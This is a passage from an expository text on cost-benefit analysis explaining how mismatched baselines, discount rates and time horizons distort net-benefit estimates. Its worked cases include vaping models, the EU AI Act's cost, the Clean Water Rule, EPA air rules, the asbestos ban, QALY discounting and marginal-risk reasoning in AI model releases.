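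On average, vaping in 2014 led 2,070 more smokers to quit long-term, with a 95 per cent range from 42,900 fewer to 46,200 more. It also led 168,000 more people to become long-term smokers, with a range from 114,000 to 229,000. The net result was a loss of 1.51 million life-years.

| | Levy, optimistic | Levy, pessimistic | Soneji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use studied** | Near-complete replacement of smoking over ten years | Less complete replacement | Actual use in 2014 |
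| **Danger of vaping relative to smoking** | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| **Effect on smokers** | Smoking falls to 5% of the population | Smoking falls to 10% | Almost no extra quitting |
| **Effect on young people** | Those who would have smoked vape instead | 1.5 times as many vape as would have smoked | Never-smokers who try vaping have 3.5 times the odds of starting to smoke |
| **Life-years** | 86.7 million gained | 20.8 million gained | 1.51 million lost |

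One model covers decades of replacement and the other a single year's use, so the sizes of their totals cannot be compared. The totals still have opposite signs, and the assumed risk of vaping does not explain why. Soneji and colleagues used the same low risk as Levy's optimistic scenario. When they raised it to about half that of smoking, the loss grew only from 1.51 million to 1.60 million life-years, because so few smokers in their model switch successfully.

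The explanation lies in the models' assumptions about behaviour. Levy's model assumes that smoking falls steeply. In *Assuming ecigs will cut smoking does not prove that ecigs will save lives*, the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz (2017) ran the model with the same fall in smoking but no e-cigarettes. That version prevented 7.0 million deaths, compared with 6.6 million in Levy's optimistic scenario. All of the gain therefore comes from the assumed fall in smoking, and vaping slightly reduces that gain. Glantz's version has the same weakness, because it assumes that taxes, smoke-free laws and anti-smoking advertising could reduce smoking just as fast.

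Levy's team said they were studying a hypothetical strategy, not predicting use. Their estimate of technical potential is a good guide to whether near-complete switching would be worthwhile, but subtracting from it the harm that Soneji and colleagues found would mix two different populations of vapers.

In the model by Soneji and colleagues, the health effect of a change in vaping depended on which group changed its behaviour. They took their behavioural assumptions from pooled studies of real users. Smokers who vaped had slightly lower odds of quitting than those who did not (an odds ratio of 0.86), according to a review that Glantz had co-written. Young people who had tried vaping had 3.5 times the odds of starting to smoke, according to an earlier review by Soneji's own group. Assuming 20 per cent more vaping among adults trying to quit did not change the net loss, because vaping had almost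 no effect on those adults. Assuming 20 per cent less vaping among young never-smokers reduced the loss by 20 per cent, to 1.21 million life-years.

The link between youth vaping and smoking thus determines the size of the loss, but removing it would not by itself make vaping beneficial. With an odds ratio of 1, meaning that vaping has no effect on whether young people start smoking, the chance of a net gain was still only 47.6 per cent. If the youth effect stayed as it was, vapers would have to quit smoking at about two and a half times the rate of other smokers for a net gain to have a 50 per cent chance. Soneji and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether vaping causes young people to smoke. The studies allowed for known differences between teenagers who vape and those who don't, but teenagers who try vaping may be the kind who would have tried smoking anyway.

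Adult and youth uptake may also be linked, so it is risky to choose their rates separately. Matthew Peters of Macquarie University, commenting on Glantz's critique, calculated that Levy's scenarios require 83 per cent of the boys and 70 per cent of the girls who would have become smokers to vape instead. Marketing strong enough to do that would probably also reach teenagers who would never have smoked. Levy's pessimistic scenario allows for some of this, but the optimistic one does not.

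The version of the product matters too. Soneji and colleagues did not know which devices people were using in 2014. The main trial they drew on tested first-generation e-cigarettes, which deliver nicotine poorly, while third-generation devices deliver it about as well as cigarettes. Three studies found quitting rates high enough for a net gain, but these were among heavy users (34 per cent of the vapers in that study), daily users of refillable tank devices (12 per cent) and people who had vaped for at least two years (14 per cent). The average quitting rate among everyone who vaped in 2014 is therefore a poor guide to the rate among committed users of good devices, and vice versa.

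Other models mostly agree with Levy's. *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* (Lee, Abrams and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen models and found that most predicted a health gain. Tobacco companies had funded six of the thirteen, and several of the reviewers worked for such companies. More important here, the models usually used hypothetical rates for how many people take up products and switch between them. If most of the models share an optimistic assumption about uptake, their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption is right.

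Uptake has changed a great deal since both models appeared. Past-month vaping among American high-school students rose from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 11.3 per cent in 2016. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a yearly government survey, it was 27.5 per cent in 2019 and 7.8 per cent in 2024. The model built on 2014 use would have given a much larger loss for 2019 than for 2024. Cigarette smoking among these students fell from 8.0 per cent in 2016 to 1.7 per cent in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with vaping leading many of them to smoke, though other policies were also reducing smoking. Adult smoking was down to about 11 per cent by 2023, close to the final level in Levy's pessimistic scenario and far from the 5 per cent in the optimistic one. Some of that fall would have happened without e-cigarettes.

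### The cost of the EU AI Act

A similar dispute over scope arose when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-industry American think tank. Tech Monitor reported that, under this estimate, the yearly cost would exceed €10 billion by 2025.

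Mueller had taken the underlying figures from a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had carried out for the Commission. CEPS (2021) published a reply that September, disputing how the Center had used them. The main issue was the share of AI systems that count as high-risk. In simplified form, the yearly cost is

C = S × h × k

where S is total spending on AI, h the share of it that goes on high-risk systems, and k the extra cost of compliance per euro spent on such a system. The Commission expected h to be between 5 and 15 per cent. Anyone who applies k to all AI spending has in effect set h at 100 per cent, and if the true share is a tenth, a bill of €10 billion a year becomes €1 billion. Mueller agreed about what was at stake, telling a reporter, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that the debate rested on how many systems the law would class as high-risk.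 The two sides also disagreed about k. Mueller included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros, while Commission staff left it out because, they said, most AI companies already had one.

The share of AI systems that are high-risk hardly matters to an individual firm, because its own system either is high-risk or isn't. A cost estimate for one firm can therefore be right even if the total for Europe is wrong by a factor of ten. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release that accompanied Mueller's report, gives a cost of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm that deploys a high-risk system. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a critique of both the Commission's and the Center's figures, also focuses on single enterprises and leaves the wider economy for later.

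Any estimate of the Act's benefits should also account for the share of AI systems that are high-risk, though neither side in this dispute was estimating benefits. A defender who uses a share of 10 per cent to show that the Act is cheap should use the same share when describing how many people it protects. An opponent who applies the cost to every AI system in Europe should credit the Act with making all of them safer. The SEC made this kind of mistake with investment companies.

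After the dispute, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still used the €31 billion figure in its headline to argue for postponing the Act. The article cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, which comes to €16.5 billion over five years, about half the headline figure.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a "digital omnibus" that would simplify several digital laws. It estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This estimate leaves out any harm the postponed rules would have prevented in the meantime. The savings from the delay and the harm it allows would both grow with the number of high-risk systems that firms put into use before the rules apply.

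## Different comparison worlds and different lists of effects

A benefit model and a harm model can assume the same number of users for a technology and still give a false net benefit if they compare the technology with different worlds. The net benefit can also be false if an effect is counted on only one side, as in the Commission's estimate of what postponing the high-risk rules would save.

### The baseline error

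Let b(w) be the total good, and h(w) the total harm, that people experience in world w, both in money. Call the world with the new technology T, and suppose there are two candidates for the world without it, 0 and 1. If both teams compare T with world 0, the net benefit is

N₀ = [b(T) − b(0)] − [h(T) − h(0)]

If the harm team uses world 1 instead, the subtraction gives

[b(T) − b(0)] − [h(T) − h(1)] = N₀ + [h(1) − h(0)]

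If world 0 is the right comparison, the result overstates the net benefit by h(1) − h(0), the harm that world 1 contains beyond world 0. The harm team treated this harm as background, while the benefit team compared the new technology with a world that has neither this harm nor the good that came with it. If world 1 is the right comparison, the result is instead too high by b(1) − b(0), the good that people in world 1 already enjoy and that the benefit team credited to the new technology.

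Suppose farmers use a hypothetical pesticide that saves $50 million of crops a year and causes $30 million of illness. A new one would save $60 million of crops and cause $45 million of illness. Compared with no pesticide, the new product yields a gain of $15 million a year. Compared with the old product, it saves an extra $10 million of crops and causes an extra $15 million of illness, for a loss of $5 million. Now suppose the maker's economists compare treated fields with untreated ones, while the toxicologists compare future illness with illness today, when farmers use the old product. Subtracting the toxicologists' $15 million from the economists' $60 million gives a gain of $45 million, three times the gain over using no pesticide. If the baselines are swapped, the result is $10 million minus $45 million, a loss of $35 million.

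The gain of $15 million and the loss of $5 million are each correct for a different baseline. The new product makes the country worse off if the old one will stay on sale whatever the regulator decides, but it is worth having if the regulator is about to ban the old one anyway. Choosing a baseline largely means predicting what will happen if the new product is not approved.

### Fixed and moving baselines

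*Circular A-4*, in the 2003 version that US agencies are again using, normally requires a baseline without the rule. The EPA guidelines add that this baseline should be a likely future that includes rules that are already final and controls that are certain to arrive by another route, such as a court order, even if nobody has yet put them into effect. Analysts usually assume that firms obey existing rules, so if half the factories in an industry are breaking an old limit, the cost of bringing them into line and the resulting cleaner air both count toward the old rule. The guidelines also warn that a new rule will cost less and achieve less in a declining industry than in a growing one.

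A static baseline assumes that present conditions will continue, while a moving, or dynamic, baseline forecasts how they will change. Whittington, in *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, a set of comments on the 2023 revision of the circular, prefers the word "dynamic" to the official "analytic" because "analytic" suggests that the baseline has an undisputed technical answer. Whittington also points out that expecting no change is itself a forecast.

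The choice between a static and a moving baseline can decide whether a rule seems to have any effect. Whittington uses the example of a pollutant that nobody has regulated yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emissions are 100 tonnes a year now and would reach 120 in ten years without a rule. A cap at 100 tonnes prevents no emissions against the static baseline, but it prevents 20 tonnes a year by the end of the decade against the moving one. If the regulator later lowers the cap to 80 tonnes, the tightening prevents another 20, and the two caps together prevent 40. People may reasonably want to know the effect of either the tightening or the whole policy, so Whittington recommends publishing both. It would be a mistake to pair the benefits of an interim rule with the costs of the final one.

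Mixing a static baseline with a moving one can also make a loss look like a gain. Suppose each tonne costs $1 million to remove and would have done $0.8 million of damage, so each tonne removed loses $0.2 million. Engineers working from today's emissions find that a cap of 80 tonnes means removing 20 tonnes, at a cost of $20 million. Epidemiologists working from the forecast credit the cap with removing 40 tonnes, worth $32 million. Subtracting the engineers' cost from the epidemiologists' benefit gives a gain of $12 million a year, but removing 40 tonnes would cost $40 million, so the cap loses $8 million a year.

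Whittington thinks agencies should routinely use several moving baselines, partly because the future is uncertain. If unregulated emissions could reach anywhere from 110 to 140 tonnes, a cap of 80 prevents between 30 and 60. Groups may also disagree about the future for reasons that more data won't settle, such as who holds a property right or how to read climate science. They may not all accept an analysis as legitimate unless it includes each group's baseline. Analysts can also bias the result by picking the forecast with the most pollution if they want a rule to pass, or the least if they want it to fail. Publishing several baselines exposes this choice, which in the example doubles the benefit without any change to the estimate of damage per tonne.

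One objection to using more baselines is that they give officials more results to choose from. A minister can quote the most favorable of three figures as easily as an analyst can calculate only that one. More baselines also create more opportunities for honest error, because three baselines allow nine pairings of a benefit with a harm, and only three are consistent. The EPA shares some of these concerns and considers a single baseline enough in most cases. It advises agencies to limit the number of additional ones and usually prefers to vary individual assumptions within one baseline.

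Whittington claims only that using several baselines reduces bias "to some extent", which seems right. It helps when the agency fixes the baselines before seeing the results and publishes every result. Whittington's proposal for common assumptions would do more to answer the objection. The White House's reviewing office already tells agencies which discount rates to use, and Whittington wants it to set assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and climate too, so that the health department and the EPA don't each choose their own. The office made only minor changes to its draft on baselines, and agencies kept their discretion.

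### The two analyses of the Clean Water Rule

The Clean Water Act, the main US law against water pollution, applies only to "waters of the United States", and the government has repeatedly redefined which streams and wetlands count. In 2015 the EPA and the Army adopted a definition, the Clean Water Rule, that they expected to bring 2.84 to 4.65 per cent more sites under the Act. They estimated annual benefits of $300 million to $600 million and annual costs of $200 million to $500 million, according to Science News' *We’re probably undervaluing healthy lakes and rivers*.

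Two years later, under President Trump, the same agencies proposed to repeal the rule, which turned its costs into savings and its benefits into losses. EPA's *Economic Analysis for the Proposed Definition of “Waters of the United States”* (2017) put the savings at $162 million to $476 million a year and the losses at $34 million to $73 million, plus an unknown amount for effects without a dollar figure. In 2015 the rule's estimated benefits had slightly exceeded its costs, but now its costs seemed to be about five or six times its benefits.

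The costs had hardly changed, because the agencies took them from the 2015 analysis and adjusted them for inflation. The benefits fell because the agencies withdrew their estimate of wetland benefits, which Science News puts at up to $500 million a year in 2015. They wrote that they were confident the true value was above zero, but listed it in their tables as "not quantified". But they kept the matching costs. A builder who fills in a protected wetland has to pay to restore or create another one, and the agencies still counted $56 million to $255 million a year of these payments as a saving from repeal.

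Regrouping the 2017 figures shows how much this matters. The ranges below run from the lowest estimate to the highest, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Costs avoided by repeal | Benefits lost by repeal |
|---|---|---|
| **Runoff from building sites and large livestock farms** | 37–72 | 34–73 |
| **Wetland replacement and permit applications** | 85–338 | Not quantified |
| **Oil spills, pesticides, stream restoration and state reviews** | 41–67 | Not quantified |
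| **Total** | 162–476 | 34–73 |

Repeal roughly breaks even on the only programmes with dollar figures for both costs and benefits. Almost all of its apparent gain comes from items with a cost figure but no benefit figure. The 2015 analysis had a similar but smaller fault. It also gave no benefit figure for the items in the third row, so it probably understated the rule's value.

The agencies dropped the wetland estimate because it rested on ten studies published between 1986 and 2000, which asked or inferred what households would pay to preserve wetlands. They reasoned that public attitudes might have changed since then and that statistical methods had improved. Three economists, Kevin Boyle, Matthew Kotchen and Kerry Smith, replied in *Science* that the agencies could have examined ten newer studies, and that public support for protecting the environment had held steady for three decades.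 *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, agreed that the age of a study doesn't justify a value of zero. But it conceded that much of the research concerns large or famous waters such as the Everglades, and that few studies value the small upstream waters that the rule was about, a limitation the agencies could have reflected with a lower figure.

The agencies' other main reason was that some states might keep protecting waters that the federal government no longer protected. That uncertainty is real, but it affects both the savings and the losses from repeal, as the agencies acknowledged. If states kept protecting a third of the waters, both would fall by about a third, and the net figure would shrink without changing sign. The agencies nevertheless used this uncertainty to justify removing only a benefit.

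The baseline was also open to dispute. A federal court had suspended the 2015 rule a few weeks after it took effect, so the older definition already applied when the agencies proposed to restore it. Measured against that situation, repeal had no costs or benefits. The agencies considered this baseline but chose one in which the 2015 rule was fully in effect, because a court could lift the suspension at any time and because their practice was to include every final rule. That choice is defensible, but in the same document they used the existing legal position to explain why repeal needed no separate study of small businesses. In a memo later that year on a related proposal, the EPA (2017) set out two ways of defining the baseline.

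For the final repeal in 2019, the EPA used several baselines, which differed in how far they assumed states would step in. The assumption that states would do so drew criticism again when the agencies adopted a narrower replacement rule in 2020. Boyle, a co-author of a later *Science* article on that rule, told Virginia Tech (2021) that no research supported this assumption and that the EPA had misclassified many of the states it expected to step in.

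### Cleaner air without a money value

For its gas turbine rule of January 2026, the EPA gave a dollar figure for costs but not for health effects, and this began a general practice. In its analysis of the rule, the EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone, which nitrogen oxides help to form, but would still estimate emissions in tons.

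The agency argued that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It especially criticized the shortcut of multiplying every ton of pollution by one national average value, since a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released far from anyone. It also said that harm becomes harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and that it might be right to treat exposure below the legal limits separately. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that leaving out a money value did not mean ignoring people's health. The agency said it would resume assigning money values once updated models were good enough.

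Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer these points one by one. Hubbell once led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for valuing cleaner air. The software already produces a full range of results alongside its central estimate, and the EPA had for years added tests of what happens if low concentrations do less harm. Hubbell and Krupnick also observe that the agency holds costs to a lower standard. Its range of costs for the turbine rule reflects how many turbines companies might build, not how much each might cost. The EPA's estimate of fuel savings also supports their point, because it uses a single natural gas price, $3.43 per million British thermal units, for all thirty years.

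The missing health figure could change the verdict on the turbine rule. The rule tightens the limits for some turbines, which the EPA expects to cost companies $19.4 million up to 2032, discounted at 3 per cent. It loosens the limit for large, efficient turbines that run at no more than 45 per cent of capacity. Their owners save $53.2 million to $106.4 million, mostly on fuel, so the rule as a whole saves between $33.8 million and $87.0 million. But the efficient turbines emit more nitrogen oxides. The EPA's yearly figures to 2032 add up to a cut of 765 tons if companies build two such turbines and an increase of 220 tons if they build four. The rule saves the most money in the four-turbine case, where it also increases pollution, but only the savings have a dollar value.

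The EPA also counted thirty years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but listed emissions only up to 2032. If the extra emissions continue for thirty years too, and the analyst discounts both savings and damage at 3 per cent, health damage of about $11,000 a ton would cancel the savings from the looser limit. The EPA no longer publishes the values per ton that readers would need to judge whether the damage is that high.

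In the following months the practice spread to three final major EPA rules, which discussed health only in words and weakened limits on pollution from vehicles, power plants and large waste incinerators, Resources reports. Leaving out the value of health effects doesn't always favour the agency's decision. In 2026 the EPA repealed tougher limits on toxic metals from coal and oil plants without valuing the harm to health, although its own 2024 estimates would have supported the repeal. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the EPA had expected the limits to cost companies $860 million over the ten years from 2028 and yield half as much in benefits, $300 million of it from better health and the rest from less damage to the climate. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) examines the agency's choice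 not to value the harm to health.

The sums are much larger for carbon dioxide from power plants. In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits. Its fact sheet (EPA 2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion and dismissed the environmental benefits of the old limits in a phrase. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants*, a study of the repeal as first proposed, combined the effects on health with the power industry's finances and found a net cost to society of $128.9 billion up to 2050. The study also criticised the baseline, because the EPA had assessed the proposal with modelling from 2024 although official forecasts of electricity demand had risen since then.

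Sometimes an announcement reports only the savings from an analysis that also counts costs. President Trump credited the repeal of vehicle emission standards with $1.3 trillion in savings, but E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* points out that other costs exceed that sum in the EPA's own analysis.

### Marginal risk in AI releases

AI companies face the baseline question whenever they consider releasing a model. Several have judged a model's danger by its marginal risk, the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. In the notation above, marginal risk is h(T) − h(1), where world 1 contains everything already available.

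For a decision about a single release, the right measure of harm is the harm that the release adds. If a chatbot only repeats information found in any university library, withholding it prevents almost no harm and deprives chemistry students of a useful tutor. A company that counted every misuse of its model, including misuse that would have happened anyway, would overstate the harm the release causes.

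The same reasoning applies to benefits. People who could not use the new model would mostly use a rival's, so the benefit of the release is only what the new model does better. A company that counts everything its customers achieve with the model, but only the marginal harm, repeats the pesticide maker's mistake. This error grows as rival models improve, because the marginal harm and the true benefit both shrink while the claimed benefit stays the same.

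The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves with each release. Suppose a safety policy forbids any release that adds more than $30 million a year of expected harm to the world as it stands, and ten models in a row each add $20 million. All ten pass, and together they add $200 million a year. The same limit measured from a fixed starting point would have stopped the second model. Whittington's example of successive pollution caps has the same structure in reverse. In both cases, it would help to publish the effect of the latest step and the total effect of all the steps so far.

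A moving baseline can also be circular. If two companies each expect the other to release a dangerous model, each can truthfully call its own marginal risk small, even if both would have held back had they been sure the other would. A baseline should describe the world without the decision, so when one company's release makes a rival's more likely, the first company's risk estimate should include part of the harm from the rival's model.

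OpenAI used both a fixed and a moving baseline in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. To decide whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021. But the company also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change. These conditions limit drift but don't prevent it, since each adjustment in a series could pass the check. The framework didn't quantify the benefits of a release, so it left open whether OpenAI would compare them with 2021 or with the rival's model.

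How far a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards also depends on whether the rival's model will remain available. If the model runs only on the rival's servers, the rival can withdraw it, and the baseline then moves back. Withdrawal is no longer possible once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model.

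## Different discount rates and time horizons

A benefit team and a harm team can agree on who will use a technology, what would happen without it and which effects to count, but still disagree about what a dollar in fifty years is worth today. This disagreement matters most when the benefits come early and the harms come late, as with many pollutants. The table gives present values at three discount rates that US agencies have used since 2003.

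| Years until the loss | Value kept at 2% | Value kept at 3% | Value kept at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 82% | 74% | 51% |
| **30** | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| **50** | 37% | 23% | 3.4% |
| **100** | 14% | 5.2% | 0.1% |

A harm fifty years away counts for eleven times as much at a 2 per cent discount rate as at 7 per cent. In a table from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, saving 10,000 people a century from now counts the same as saving 520 people today at 3 per cent, or 12 at 7 per cent.

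Either rate may be defensible, but using one for the gains and the other for the losses can create a net benefit out of nothing. Suppose a technology yields $100 million and does $100 million of harm every year for fifty years. At 3 per cent the gains have a present value of $2.57 billion, and at 7 per cent the harm has a present value of $1.38 billion. Subtraction gives a gain of $1.19 billion from a technology that leaves nobody better off on balance. If the benefit team uses the rate r_B and the harm team r_H, a dollar of harm in year t has this weight relative to a dollar of benefit in the same year:

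w(t) = [(1 + r_B) / (1 + r_H)]^t

With rates of 3 and 7 per cent, the weight is 96 cents after one year and 15 cents after fifty.

### Horizons that end too early

An analyst who ignores effects after a certain year gives them a weight of zero. No finite discount rate does that, so a cut-off works like a rate that jumps to infinity at that point. Suppose a filter prevents $10 million of harm a year for fifty years, which is worth $257 million at a 3 per cent discount rate. Counting only the first thirteen years reduces this to $106 million, the same as counting all fifty years at 9.3 per cent. If the harm the filter prevents would take twenty years to appear, the thirteen-year calculation misses all of it.

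Time horizons don't match when only the benefit estimates or only the harm estimates stop early, as the emissions estimates did in the EPA's 2026 gas turbine rule. The White House's short-lived 2023 guidance required agencies to extend their analyses far enough to capture every cost and benefit that could affect the decision, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

### The asbestos ban

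In 1989 the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral whose dust causes cancer. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting. The agency compared the costs with both figures, discounting the costs each time. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban and commented on how the agency had accounted for time.

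The court chose the version that discounted both costs and benefits, because "it would skew the results to discount only costs". It reasoned that analysts have to discount costs because a cost a firm can postpone hurts less than one it must pay now, and that a fair comparison requires discounting benefits too. This explains why costs need a discount rate, but the court mostly assumed that lives need the same one.

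The court also objected that the EPA discounted from the year a worker breathed the dust, although the illness might appear decades later. At 3 per cent, a thirty-year delay removes a further 59 per cent of the value. If every illness took that long to appear, the 148 lives would be discounted to about 61.

The judges were more troubled by the time horizon. The EPA had counted lives saved only in the thirteen years up to 2000, then used all later ones, which it called "unquantified benefits", to defend the most expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives by 2000 at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. The court pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended. It accepted that unquantified benefits can tip a close case, but not that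 an agency can create a large unquantified benefit by ending its count early.

Correcting one of these faults would raise the total, and correcting the other would lower it. If the ban prevented the same exposure every year, extending the count from thirteen years to fifty would multiply the benefits by 2.4 at a 3 per cent discount rate, which would almost exactly offset the effect of discounting for a thirty-year delay in illness. The real gain from a longer count would probably have been smaller, because manufacturers were already abandoning asbestos. For instance, most new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes.

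The court offered its remarks on discounting as guidance for a second attempt by the EPA. It overturned the ban mainly because the agency had not examined milder measures, had ignored the dangers of substitutes and had adopted an important method of estimating exposure after the hearings closed. Even when costs were discounted and lives were not, the mismatch that most favoured the agency, the court found costs as high as $74 million per life for some products. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA did not try again for decades to use the same law to ban a chemical already on the market.

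### The Keeler–Cretin argument

*Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) had made a stronger argument for equal rates eight years before the ruling. Economists already knew that if a saved life has a fixed price in money, lives and money must have the same discount rate, because an analyst can convert each life into dollars in the year it is saved and then discount the dollars. Keeler and Cretin wanted an argument that would also hold where benefits are hard to price. They showed that if analysts discount costs but not benefits, programmes are "always improved by delay".

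Suppose a one-off screening campaign costs $10 million and saves ten lives whenever it takes place. An analyst discounts money at 5 per cent a year but does not discount lives. If the campaign starts now, each life saved costs $1 million. If it starts in ten years, the present value of the cost falls to $6.1 million, but the analyst still counts ten lives, so each costs $614,000. After a century's delay, each costs $7,600. Waiting another year always looks better, so the campaign never starts.

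In general, if C is the cost, L the number of lives, r the discount rate for money and s the rate for lives, the cost per life after a delay of n years is

(C / L) × [(1 + s) / (1 + r)]^n

The bracket is less than 1 whenever lives are discounted at a lower rate than costs. If the rates are equal, it is 1, so delay doesn't change the cost per life and only postpones the net gain. A worthwhile campaign should then start immediately.

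The argument holds only if the cost of saving a life does not rise much over time. If that cost rises by a fraction c each year, the bracket becomes (1 + c)(1 + s) / (1 + r), and delay stops looking attractive once c exceeds roughly the gap between the two rates. In the screening example, that would take a rise of more than 5 per cent a year.

Some economists doubt that the paradox matters in practice, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to measuring health. A health service rarely faces the choice that Keeler and Cretin describe, because a patient who is ill now cannot wait fifty years for treatment, and a campaign in the next decade would help different people. The paradox is still useful as a check, because weights that imply a good programme should never begin are wrong even if nobody would act on them.

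### When unequal rates are right

The simpler argument for equal rates assumes that the money value of an effect stays constant. Gravelle and Smith challenged this assumption for health in 2001, and Gravelle, Brouwer and colleagues (2007), in *Discounting in Economic Evaluations*, developed the point. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. If the money value of a QALY grows by a fraction g_v each year, the discount rate for health, r_h, follows from the rate for money, r:

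1 + r_h = (1 + r) / (1 + g_v)

For small rates, the discount rate for health (r_h) is roughly the discount rate for costs (r) minus the growth rate of the value of a QALY (g_v). Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 now and gives a patient one extra QALY in ten years. If costs and health are both discounted at 3.5 per cent, the treatment costs £14,106 per QALY. If the value of a QALY also grows by 2 per cent a year, a QALY in ten years is worth 1.22 times as much as one today, and the cost per QALY falls to £11,572. Discounting health at 1.5 per cent instead of adjusting for this growth gives almost the same figure, £11,605.

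The adjustment can also change which project ranks first. Gravelle and colleagues compare two projects that each cost £100,000 now, one yielding ten QALYs after twenty years and the other seven after ten years. With costs and QALYs both discounted at 5 per cent, the quicker project is better value, at £23,270 per QALY against £26,533. Allowing for 3 per cent annual growth in the value of a QALY makes the slower project better value, at £14,691 per QALY against £17,315.

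Growth in the value of a life also removes the endless delay, provided that the discount rate for health stays above zero. Suppose the screening campaign costs $10 million, saves lives worth $12 million at today's values, and can happen only once. Money is discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, and the value of a life grows by 2 per cent a year. Starting now gives a net benefit of $2 million. The present value of the net benefit peaks at $4.2 million if the campaign starts in about 34 years, then falls towards zero with longer delays. Some delay makes sense because the campaign's price stays fixed while its results become more valuable.

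Economists disagree about whether the discount rate for health should reflect growth in the value society places on health or growth in the cost-effectiveness threshold, meaning what a health service must spend elsewhere to gain one more QALY. The National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advised the English health service on treatments, stopped discounting health at a lower rate than costs in 2004. Its advisers accepted that society will value health more highly in future, but argued that a service with a fixed budget should look at its threshold instead. *Budget allocation and the revealed social rate of time preference for health* likewise derives the health rate from growth in the threshold and the rate at which the government can save or borrow. Gravelle and colleagues reply that the threshold measures how much health a new expense displaces, not how much society values health.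 Either view can justify discounting health and costs at different rates, though the two views may imply different rates for health.

The evidence for any particular gap between the discount rates for costs and health effects is weaker than the theory. John, Koerber and Schad (2019), in *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs*, found neither empirical evidence nor a strong theoretical reason to expect the value of health, measured in consumption, to rise. The Netherlands has nevertheless used a lower rate for health effects since 2006, when its guideline set 4 per cent for costs and 1.5 per cent for health effects. In January 2024, Zorginstituut Nederland, the Dutch health care institute, published a revision that lowered the rate for costs to 3 per cent and left the rate for health effects unchanged.

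That revision reduced the implied growth in the value of health from about 2.5 per cent a year to about 1.5 per cent. *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare*, an article from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, attributes the change to economic conditions and the rates in other Dutch guidelines, neither of which concerns the value of health. If the rate for money had fallen but the implied growth had stayed the same, the formula would have required a health rate of about 0.5 per cent. The choice of discount rates affects decisions about expensive drugs. In *Cost-effectiveness of enzyme replacement therapy for type 1 Gaucher disease*, a Dutch study of a rare inherited illness, discounting costs at 4 per cent and health effects at 1.5 per cent cut the cost per QALY from €884,994 to €432,540.

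### A test for unequal rates

Dividing one plus the higher rate by one plus the lower rate and subtracting one gives the yearly growth in value implied by the gap between them. Rates of 7 and 3 per cent imply that the value of the effect with the lower rate grows by 3.9 per cent a year, or almost sevenfold in fifty years. The gap is justified if the analysts can say which effect is becoming more valuable and give evidence for that growth, but not if it exists only because two teams followed different manuals. If it is justified, the analysts should get the same net figure by raising the value explicitly each year and discounting everything at one rate.

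The same test rules out using different rates for the same kind of effect. If a vaccine prevents some deaths and causes others, each death in a given year must have the same weight, whichever team counted it. The test also reveals double counting. In the £10,000 example, an analyst who raises the value of a QALY by 2 per cent a year and also discounts health at 1.5 per cent will get £9,520 per QALY, which is too low. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* recommends that analysts state the ethical positions behind their rates and the economic implications of those rates. The implied growth in the value of a QALY is probably the most useful of these to publish.

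### Economic growth and the discount rate

The discount rate for money also depends on how rich people will be. Economists often derive it from a rule named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

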